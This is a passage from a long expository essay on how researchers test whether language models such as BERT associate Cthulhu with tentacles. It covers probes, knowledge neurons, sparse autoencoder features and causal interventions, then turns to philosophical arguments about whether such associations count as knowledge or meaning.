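The results suggest that a model might learn little from a few scattered mentions of Cthulhu, because it could lose what it gained from each mention before the next. BERT went through its training text about forty times, which should have helped it learn even rare passages. But when OLMo saw the same wording repeatedly, it learned exact sentences better than paraphrases. BERT's training hid different words on different passes, which may have reduced this problem.

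Experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues show more clearly the difference between memorizing a text and learning to use it. The models learned to predict structured lists of facts almost perfectly, but they learned less from them than from varied documents. However, there were far fewer lists than documents, so the smaller amount of text may partly explain this result.

Tests with invented facts still require a comparison group. The researchers trained models on documents about two thirds of their invented events, then asked about all of the events, using only questions that GPT-4o had failed to answer without the documents. Accuracy rose for the events in the training text, but it rose almost as much for the omitted events. They therefore suspected that the models relied on general patterns, although the documents about different events may also have overlapped. A test with Vorthag should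 include another invented monster that appears nowhere in the training text. If "tentacles" became just as likely for that monster as for Vorthag, the model would have learned what the new stories tend to contain rather than anything specific to Vorthag.

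## Finding associations inside the network

Two models can give "tentacles" the same probability after "Cthulhu" for different reasons. One may have learned a direct link between the two words from repeated phrases. In the other, "Cthulhu" may first activate the concept of something like an octopus, which then makes "tentacles" likely. Testing more sentences may not distinguish the models, because enough direct links can produce the same predictions on any list of sentences. A model can also retain information that doesn't appear in some of its output. The model that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget *Harry Potter* avoided the books' terms in its stories but still answered trivia questions about the books.

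Researchers study the vectors that a network computes between the prompt and the prediction. They can train a classifier to identify a property from the vectors, look for single units that affect a prediction, or split the vectors into parts with recognizable meanings.

### Reading a property with a probe

A probe takes a model's internal vector for a word and predicts a property of that word. The model's own weights stay fixed while the probe learns. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the vector h by a table of learned numbers A, adds a constant for each possible answer, and turns the results into probabilities:

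P(answer) = softmax(Ah + b)

A tester could collect sentences about a hundred monsters, leave out any that mention body parts, and take BERT's vector for each name. The tester would then train a probe on these vectors to separate monsters with tentacles from those without. Good accuracy would suggest that the vectors encode which monsters have tentacles, but the probe could also memorize from its labelled examples that Cthulhu has tentacles, even if the vectors only identified the names.

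Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorize. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but each word gets one random answer, which counts as correct wherever the word appears. Their main example is labelling parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. In the real task, "run" is a noun in "a run" and a verb in "they run". In the control task, it might be an adverb in both. The model can't have learned this random tag in training, so the probe has to recognize the word and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

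They tried this on ELMo, a slightly older language model than BERT. The results, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so almost all its extra capacity helped with memorizing.

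Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. The linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored well partly because its vectors are easier to match to their words. The same could be true of BERT's early layers, where a name's vector contains little information from the rest of the sentence.

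For the monsters, a suitable control task would be to predict the result of a coin toss assigned to each name. If the probe got 92% right on tentacles and 89% on coin tosses (invented numbers), the 92% would be little evidence about what BERT encodes. But this control works only when the same names appear in the training and test sentences. If the test used new names, their coin tosses would be random to the probe, and any probe would score about 50%.

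Testing the probe on new names rules out memorization, much as new adjectives did in Apidianaki and Garí Soler's test of typical properties. But the probe could still learn from its examples that sea monsters tend to have tentacles, then apply this to Cthulhu, whose vector might encode only that it lives in the sea. The examples should therefore include sea monsters without tentacles, such as Godzilla and Leviathan.

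Later researchers agreed that probes need a control but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" has a single tag throughout the control task, while in English it can be a noun or a verb. This makes a pure memorizer the best system for the control task, so the two tasks differ in more than the randomness of their answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a new kind of probe that got 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that has to memorize many cases needs a longer message, even if its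 accuracy is high.

Even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. BERT's vector for Cthulhu might contain enough information for a probe to identify it as a tentacled monster, even if BERT's prediction of the missing word depends on something else. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the prediction changes.

### Neurons for particular facts

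Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made such changes in the smaller BERT. The small network that follows attention in each layer expands a vector's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them to 768 again. Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is a neuron, and the number it holds is its activation. A neuron uses one set of weights to compare the incoming vector with a stored pattern, and it becomes active when the two match. It adds a second set of weights to the outgoing vector, in proportion to its activation. In principle, a neuron could match text about Ireland's capital and add weights that make "Dublin" more likely.

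To find such neurons, Dai and colleagues gave every neuron at the gap an attribution score:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation in the sentence, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a fraction α of that activation. The program raises the neuron from zero to its normal level in 20 steps, measures at each step how steeply the probability is rising, and adds up the results.

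If nothing else changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with it set to zero. In a made-up example, if "tentacles" has a probability of 0.06 normally and 0.05 with one neuron set to zero, that neuron's score is 0.01.

A neuron can score highly in one sentence because of the sentence's grammar or a nearby word, so the researchers used nearly nine phrasings per relation and kept only the neurons that scored highly in most of them. Across 27,738 facts from T-REx, one of LAMA's sources, they found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. That is a tiny share of the model's 36,864 neurons, partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five.

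They then changed the neurons' activations and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer:

| Neurons changed | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution scores | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Highest activations | −1.47% | −1.27% |

These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35, which might still leave the right answer in first place. The fall is also not very surprising, because the attribution score already measures how much probability is lost when a neuron goes to zero, and these neurons have high scores. The rise after doubling is better evidence, since the score doesn't cover activations above the normal level.

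Some of the neurons appear to be associated with a relation more than with a single fact. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 neurons, while two facts with different relations shared an average of 0.09. If the neurons for Cthulhu's tentacles also affected the model's predictions about Dracula's fangs, they might have more to do with body parts in general than with Cthulhu.

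The neurons responded to more than the two names in a fact. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were most active in sentences that describe it as the capital and largest city, and nearly inactive in travel writing that mentions both places. But the sentences that activated them most also contain the word "capital", so the neurons could be responding to the wording. Across the whole collection, average activation was 0.485 in web texts that contained both names, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 in texts chosen only for containing the subject, with random words hidden. Part of the difference may arise because the hidden word was a place or a company in the first group, but could be a word like "the" or "went" in the second.

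Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They edited the outgoing weights of about four neurons, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Random neurons are a weak comparison because most are probably almost inactive in any given sentence, so changing their outgoing weights hardly affects the output. Neurons as active as the original four would have been a fairer comparison.

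Removing a whole relation worked more cleanly. Setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on birthplaces, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the typical probability BERT gave the right birthplace, already very low, roughly halved.

### Do these neurons store facts or wording?

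Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar rather than facts about the world. They looked for neurons that make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. The method found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every pairing of a plural noun with "these" or "those".

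Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of words the search had not covered, including "several", "both" and "various". This would make sense if the neuron encoded plurality, but "scattered" became less likely too, and it only tends to come before plural nouns, as "scattered rioting" shows. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks co-occurrence instead of a rule of grammar. They say such neurons hold "token expression patterns", and argue that the neurons that supposedly store facts do too.

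They also found the effects too small to support strong claims. Switching off the neurons reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of the examples in their main grammar tests. But this is weaker evidence against stored information than it seems, because the rest of the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Dai and colleagues had already suggested that more spread-out relations would need changes to more neurons.

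Their other evidence comes from tests of ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another. ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time on the sentences it targeted in GPT-2 XL, a large version of GPT-2. But after the researchers used it to change Canada's capital to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" by naming Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

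One of their examples is unfair to the method. The edited model went on to call Rome the capital of Italy, which was still true because the edit had not given Italy a new capital. The dentist example is a much stronger objection, but a failed edit mainly shows that the edit missed some of the places where the model stores the association. The original GPT-2 XL completed both dentist sentences correctly, so its own association was broader than the one the edit introduced.

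Co-occurrence is a weak objection to the claim about Cthulhu, because a link learned from it is still an association. The grammar result is a more practical problem. "Cthulhu has many ____" needs a plural, such as "tentacles", so the search would probably find the plural neuron and wrongly identify it as encoding knowledge about Cthulhu. Varying the phrasing would not fix this if every version needed a plural. It would be better to attribute the difference between the log probabilities of "tentacles" and "fangs", which a general preference for plurals should hardly affect.

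### Splitting activity into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders produce a different unit of analysis, called a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that features are easier to interpret than the units other methods produce. Researchers can find features using only a large collection of the model's internal vectors, without labels.

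*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. An encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from it:

z = f(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The functions f and g are simple and apply to each number separately. In a common version, f replaces negative values with zero and g changes nothing. Training rewards the autoencoder for making ĥ close to h while keeping nearly all of z at zero. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and each feature has a fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results. In an invented example, the vector after "The giant squid waved its" might be 3 times a direction for sea animals, plus 2 times one for body parts, plus a remainder. A person or another model then reads the texts in which each feature is most active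 and writes a label for it.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. Attention carries information from a name to the position where the model makes its prediction, so its output is a sensible place to look for associations. In the eleventh of the twelve layers, an average of 16 of the 24,576 features were active at a time. The researchers could interpret 80% of a sample of 30 features. When they replaced the layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the predictions kept 85% of the benefit that the output normally provides. The missing 15% could include whatever the model uses for a rare name like Cthulhu.

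### The feature for squid and tentacles

The feature that raises both "Squid" and "tentacles" comes from this layer. Neuronpedia gives "Sponge" a score of 9.34, "Squid" 8.44, "squid" 6.16, "ikini" 5.46, "tentacles" 3.83 and "jelly" 3.73. These are added to the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If the feature's activation were one, the difference of 5.51 between "Sponge" and "tentacles" would multiply the probability of "Sponge" by a factor about 250 times as large as the one for "tentacles". GPT-2 rescales its vectors before the final step, so the real factor would differ.

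The words fit *SpongeBob SquarePants* very well. Besides Bikini Bottom, the cartoon has jellyfish and a character called Squidward Tentacles. This closely parallels the claim about Cthulhu, since words that are related in zoology also seem to be linked through a fictional world.

However, Neuronpedia's automatic label for the feature is "references to large, mythical marine creatures". GPT-4o mini wrote the label, apparently from texts marked with the feature's activation on each token. If the label is right, the feature may also respond to krakens, or even to Cthulhu, and the cartoon's vocabulary would only partly describe what activates it. Reading the texts with the highest activations would settle this, but the archived entry for the feature lists none. Reviewing them would not be hard, because the feature was active on only about 0.002% of 4.7 million tokens, or roughly a hundred.

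The list of promoted words also has limits. Its scores, which Kissane and colleagues call approximate direct effects, are calculated from the feature's direction and the network's output weights, and leave out whatever the last layer does. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why such scores can mislead. A network squeezes many features into relatively few dimensions, so a large weight can connect two components that never interact in real text. The squid feature's link to "tentacles" is no better established than a correlation until someone intervenes on the feature and the predictions change.

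Other entries show how far a feature's label can be from the words it promotes:

- A feature from an early layer of GPT-2 small has the label "mentions of the term 'Squid' and its variations". According to Neuronpedia, the words it promotes include "irrel", "ares" and "awk", which complete "squirrel", "squares" and "squawk". It seems to concern the spelling "Squ" and not the animal.
- A feature in Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model, has the label "Cthulhu Mythos". The words that Neuronpedia lists for it include "Mud" and "increment", all with scores of 0.07 or less. It comes from a middle layer, so any effect on "tentacles" may depend on later layers that the calculation ignores.
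- One feature with the label "references to horror films and related themes" promotes "Love", "Nec", "Yog" and "elder", according to Neuronpedia. These look like the beginnings of Lovecraft, his invented book the *Necronomicon* and his god Yog-Sothoth, together with his Elder Things.

Two more GPT-2 features promote "Cthulhu" itself. According to Neuronpedia, the first also promotes "humanoid", "lair", "monster" and "Cerberus", and the second promotes "haunting" and "mysterious". Neither has "squid" or "tentacles" among its ten highest words. GPT-2 small may link Cthulhu with monsters and mystery more strongly than with its anatomy, but ten words per feature are far too few to conclude that the anatomical link is missing.

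A direct test would be to run GPT-2 on "Cthulhu has many" and check whether the squid feature becomes active. Kissane and colleagues' method, which can divide a feature's activation among the earlier words that attention drew on, could show how much came from "Cthulhu". The tester would then remove the feature's direction and recompute the baseline-corrected score. If, with invented numbers, the score for "tentacles" fell from 3.4 to 2.3 while the score for "fangs" stayed the same, the feature would account for about a third of the association. If the feature never became active after "Cthulhu", it would account for none of the association, however strongly it promoted "tentacles" elsewhere.

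Researchers still disagree about whether features are better units than neurons. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that about 90% of neuron halves in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, have one main function. The halves are a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately. If this is right, single neurons in large recent models may be a better place to look for a Cthulhu association than work on older models suggested. Others in the field consider the result solid but oversold.

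### Changing an intermediate concept

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an intervention of the kind still needed for the squid feature. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could use a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

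They built a replacement for part of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. They found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Since the replacement only approximates the model, they tested the path in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote the names of capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" did the reverse.

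In one test, the researchers took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model's representation of the state helped produce its answer. The model also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the one through Texas. When the researchers tried places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. Those cases are weaker evidence, because very strong activation can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to its normal operation.

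The same design could separate the two routes from "Cthulhu" to "tentacles". A tester could give a next-word predictor the prompt "The number of arms on the animal that Cthulhu's head resembles is". If the model answers "eight", and replacing its octopus features with starfish features changes the answer to "five", that would show that a representation of an animal comes between the prompt and the number. But the starfish features might produce "five" whatever the prompt was about. To show that Cthulhu's name had activated the octopus features, the tester would also have to suppress the Cthulhu features and check that the octopus features weakened, as the Texas features did when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features.

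The Jacobian lens, a newer method, can suggest which intermediate concepts to test. It averages how small changes at an intermediate layer affect the output over many positions in text, then uses the result to translate the layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out groups of positions that give poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this result as preliminary. If the lens showed "octopus" in the middle layers after a sentence about Cthulhu that never mentioned one, that concept would be a good candidate for an intervention.

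### How complete an account can be

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those explanations cover a small part of what the model does. According to the commentary *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams also found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

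Two leading research groups have since changed direction. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems during 2025. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned more towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity directly.

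Researchers can test one association without explaining the whole network. If changing one part of the network lowered the probability of "tentacles" after "Cthulhu" but didn't change that of "fangs" after "Dracula", this would show that the part contributes to the link between Cthulhu and tentacles. Failing to find such a part would be much weaker evidence against the link, as long as most of the network remains unexplained.

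## Whether an association counts as knowledge

If careful tests showed that BERT associates Cthulhu with tentacles, some people would conclude that BERT knows something about Cthulhu. Others think that a program that has learned only from text cannot know anything, and more test scores wouldn't change their minds. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The dispute is partly about what "know" should mean and partly about what the models can do, which researchers can test.

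### An argument about GPT-2

Douglas Summers-Stay wrote *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything* for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, before GPT-3 came out. He concedes that GPT-2 has no senses and, as far as he can tell, no conscious experience, but he thinks requiring these would be too strict a test of understanding. He didn't fight in the Vietnam War, but he can understand it in an abstract way, in that he can define it, summarize it and answer questions about it in his own words. With a suitable prompt, GPT-2 could do such things too.

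His explanation is that training has connected each word to others in a large network of relations between what can reasonably be called concepts. He points out that GPT-2 says the same thing another way if someone blocks the word it was about to produce. He takes this as a sign that the model has an idea that doesn't depend on any one word.

This argument needs care because blocking a word raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Cthulhu wrapped the ship in its" the probability is 0.30 for "tentacles", 0.10 for "feelers" and 0.05 for "wings". With "tentacles" blocked, the remaining probabilities must still add up to one, so "feelers" rises to about 0.14 and "wings" to about 0.07. "Feelers" becomes the most likely word only because it was already second. That would be evidence of an idea about Cthulhu only if "feelers" were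 less likely after the name of a monster without feelers.

Summers-Stay also asked GPT-2 what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking as he entered a cave. Of the eleven answers he lists, nine mention cutting, chopping or slicing, but only one includes a head coming off. He concludes that the model's concept is approximately right. This is generous, because removing the head distinguishes decapitation from other kinds of cutting. A model that associated Cthulhu with monsters but not with tentacles would similarly be missing a distinguishing feature.

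He acknowledges other weaknesses. GPT-2 was more likely to write that polar bears are found in the Arctic than that they are found in the tropics. It was also less likely to write that they are not found in the Arctic than that they are, but he thinks this is only because "not found" is a rarer phrase than "found". He believes the model links polar bears to the Arctic largely regardless of whether a sentence affirms or denies the link, much as BERT did with robins and birds. He also cites a test on which GPT-2 did worse than chance, with sentences about whether people need their air conditioner on a hot day or a lovely day. These results can both be true, although one commenter thought they contradicted each other. Half of the true sentences in his air conditioner example are negative, so a preference for positive sentences helps as often as it hurts.

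Another commenter objected that GPT-2 can't reason with whatever understanding it has. The example was a sentence in the model's style that supports recycling because recycling doesn't help the environment, then opposes it for the same reason. People who can define and summarize something can usually reason about it too, so in people a test of one ability is a fair test of the other. The commenter argued that this correlation doesn't hold for AI. This is a strong objection, and it applies to cloze tests too. A person who fills in "tentacles" for Cthulhu could probably also say whether Cthulhu could hold two sailors at once, but we can't assume the same of BERT.

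Summers-Stay accepted part of this. He replied that GPT-2 links "recycling" to "the environment" through the relation "improves", but that its training text both affirms and denies this, so the model holds both beliefs. GPT-2 also usually named Barack Obama as the current president after one prompt, but its responses to others implied that Donald Trump was president. People hold inconsistent beliefs too, but they normally try to resolve a conflict once they notice it, and GPT-2 had no mechanism for doing so.

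A third commenter called GPT-2 a remixing engine that could not form concepts. Summers-Stay used "concept" to mean something that supports good predictions, and the commenter agreed that GPT-2 had concepts in that sense. But the commenter also wanted the model to understand why it held a belief and to use that understanding when deciding what to do. Summers-Stay then agreed that they had a similar picture of what GPT-2 could do but were using "understand" differently.

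The sceptic's standard is too demanding as a general test, since a small child can understand that dogs bark without being able to reflect on the belief. But the choice of word still matters. The commenter with the recycling example worried that people who heard that GPT-2 "understands language" would expect it to reason. Saying that BERT associates Cthulhu with tentacles avoids a similar problem, because people told that BERT "knows" Cthulhu has tentacles would expect it to reject the opposite statement.

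Summers-Stay later ran experiments on GPT-3 for Marcus and Davis (2020), two critics of the model who could not get access to it. Marcus and Davis concluded that it lacked comprehension and had learned only correlations between words. In November 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. These proofs don't settle what BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, understands.

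### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on form, the part of language that people can see or hear, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. People do this with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses. If a friend points at a plate of calamari and says "Cthulhu", the word's conventional meaning is a monster, but the friend's intent is to joke about dinner. Bender and Koller argue that nobody could recover the intents or the conventional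 meanings from text alone, because it contains only the expressions.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. O handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, O gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, because it has no idea what "bear" or "sticks" refers to.

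Bender and Koller predict that O's replies will eventually go wrong, because people keep having new things to say and O can't memorize a reply to each of them. When they gave GPT-2 the problem with the bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much better advice, but many have also been trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, while the argument is only about systems trained on text. Good advice wouldn't refute the claim about meaning anyway, because O still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, however well it replied.

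Bender and Koller make the same point with the programming language Java. A model could learn from all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub without any information about what the programs do when they run. Bender and Koller say that it would be unfair to ask this model to run a program, and that this unfairness is their point. Colleagues objected that such code includes tests that specify the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Ordinary writing also contains some explanations of words. A sentence that describes a tentacle as a long, flexible limb relates one expression to another, but it doesn't connect either to an actual limb.

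BERT is the kind of model they have in mind. Yet they say that it has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that the similarity between two words captures something about meaning. They could therefore accept that BERT associates Cthulhu with tentacles while denying that it knows what either word means. Similarly, O could learn to predict "octopus" in descriptions of Cthulhu's head without discovering that the word refers to animals like itself.

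### Concepts with nothing to point to

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story depends on the idea that words get their meaning from reference, their connection to things in the world. Many words have no such connection. Nobody can point to justice, and aphid-sized accordions don't exist, but people understand both expressions. Reference doesn't determine the meaning of "postage stamp" either. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. People can accept all of these as stamps because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

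According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning depends mainly on how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but the equation f = ma still means something to them because it relates force to mass and acceleration. Reference is one part of a concept's role, and it matters more for some concepts than for others. Meaning also comes in degrees. The word "water" meant something before anyone knew the chemical composition of water, and discovering it enriched the concept.

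Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn about these relations from text because the people who wrote it were using their concepts as they wrote. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of one. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what a model could learn from text, but it doesn't establish how much information text contains, which they treat as an empirical question.

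Cthulhu is a weaker example for Piantadosi and Hill against Bender and Koller than it seems. Nobody has ever seen Cthulhu, so BERT isn't missing an encounter that people have had. But Bender and Koller allow for intents about a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, so they can accept that "Cthulhu" has a meaning without a referent. Lovecraft's readers have also seen the sea, ships and probably an octopus, and can imagine the monster from these. BERT has no such experience, which fits the finding that text-only models did worst on sensory and bodily features. Piantadosi and Hill would say that BERT's concept lacks some of its parts, whereas Bender and Koller would say that it lacks the connection that makes words meaningful at all.

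A conceptual role also involves more than an association, because when one concept changes, related concepts have to change with it. When credit cards became a form of payment, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with them. A tester could check whether BERT makes similar adjustments by starting a passage with "In this version of the story, Cthulhu has the head of a bull" and ending it with "Cthulhu attacked the ship with its ____". "Horns" should become more likely and "tentacles" less likely. But the word "bull" might make "horns" more likely in any sentence, so the tester should also follow the same opening with "The squid attacked the ship with its ____". If "horns" gained just as much there, BERT would probably be responding to the word "bull" and not to the change in Cthulhu.

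Piantadosi and Hill also argue that nobody can tell what a model's words mean from its architecture or training data, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If this is right, it would be a mistake to dismiss BERT because it learned by filling in blanks, or to credit it with a concept of Cthulhu because its training text included articles about Lovecraft.

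### One link or many

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes inferential semantics, the relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, the relation between words and the world. Inferential semantics includes the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Piantadosi and Hill credit language models with inferential semantics, and Søgaard suspects that Bender and Koller would too if pressed. That is plausible given what Bender and Koller say about BERT, though they would probably refuse to call it meaning.

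Søgaard proposes that a language model has inferential semantics if it has a world model, meaning a network of concepts with relations that people can interpret. The network has to cover a good part of everyday life. A few links would not be enough, just as a list of two word pairs would not count as an English-German dictionary. By this standard, a link between Cthulhu and tentacles could be part of a world model but would be very weak evidence that BERT has one.

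He also describes two models that complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door". One relies on the association between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental association between Benny and doors. Intuitively, only the model that relies on "slams" understands the sentence. A BERT that completed "Cthulhu has many ____" with "tentacles" because of the words "has many" would be like the model that relies on "Benny".

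Unlike Piantadosi and Hill, Søgaard thinks that language models also have a weak form of referential semantics. Models arrange word vectors so similarly across languages that programs can match them without a dictionary, and researchers have also matched word vectors with image vectors. Bender and Koller had anticipated the point about languages. If translation learned without paired texts became as accurate as translation learned with them, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so a translation test wouldn't settle the disagreement. Matching words with images could still be useful for Cthulhu, which many artists have drawn. A tester could match BERT's vectors for ordinary animals with pictures of them, then check whether its vector for "Cthulhu" falls closer to drawings of Cthulhu than to drawings of Dracula.

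In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of something if a single internal state causes the pattern of responses we would expect from someone who knew it. BERT might predict "tentacles" after "Cthulhu has many", "feelers" in a sentence about its face and "octopus" in a sentence about its head. If one part of the network explained all three predictions, BERT could have tacit knowledge of Cthulhu's anatomy. If each came from a separate stored phrase, BERT would not have this knowledge, even though it predicted the same words. Researchers could distinguish these cases by intervening inside the network. This definition doesn't require BERT to have reasons for its predictions, so it suits a claim about associations better than most definitions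 of knowledge.

### Reasons to avoid the word "knows"

Words like "knows" and "believes" may not fit BERT, even if its associations form a rich network. Encoding that "tentacles" is a likely word after "Cthulhu has many" is not the same as knowing that Cthulhu has many tentacles. BERT fills in "Dublin is the capital of ____", "Cthulhu has many ____" and "Mary had a little ____" by the same calculation. The sentence about Dublin is true of the world, the one about Cthulhu is true of a story, and the one about Mary is a line from a nursery rhyme. People know they would have to check each one differently, whereas BERT only computes which words are likely in the gap.

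BERT can encode information about Cthulhu in the same sense that an encyclopedia contains it, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes its contents. Saying that BERT "knows" this information is harmless if everyone takes the word as shorthand, as they do when someone says a lift thinks it is on the third floor. The shorthand is riskier for language models than for lifts, because language models often produce what a knowledgeable person would write.

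Beliefs also have to respond to evidence. A reader who thinks that Cthulhu has horns can reread the story and change their mind, but BERT's weights stay fixed after training and it can't check anything. It would be too strict to say that only something that can still learn has beliefs, since people with severe amnesia remember much of what they learned before their illness. But they acquired those beliefs by dealing with the world and other people, which BERT has never done.

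Asking about beliefs makes more sense for a larger system that contains a language model and can also search for evidence and correct its answers. Fiction is an unusually easy case for such a system because the final authority on Cthulhu is Lovecraft's text, whereas checking a claim about real squid eventually requires someone to examine a squid. A chatbot that looked up Lovecraft's description of Cthulhu would be using the same evidence as a human reader.

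### What is true of Cthulhu

Most definitions of knowledge require that what is known be true, and "Cthulhu has tentacles" is an awkward example because Cthulhu doesn't exist. A common solution is to treat the sentence as short for "In Lovecraft's story, Cthulhu has tentacles", which is true. The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of such sentences in 1978. Roughly, something is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which someone tells that story as known fact. The sailors in Lovecraft's story have lungs, even without him saying so, because real sailors do and nothing in the text suggests otherwise. But he doesn't say whether Cthulhu has an even number of tentacles, and neither answer would make the world more like ours, so neither is true in the story.

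Knowing what is true in a story therefore takes ordinary knowledge as well as knowledge of the text. The answer also depends on which version of the story we mean. If a game designer gave Cthulhu horns, "Cthulhu has horns" would be true in the game but false in *The Call of Cthulhu*. BERT learned from Wikipedia and from novels by many writers, so its predictions may combine several versions of the monster. The altered Llama model made a related mistake when it attributed Quidditch to *Discworld*.

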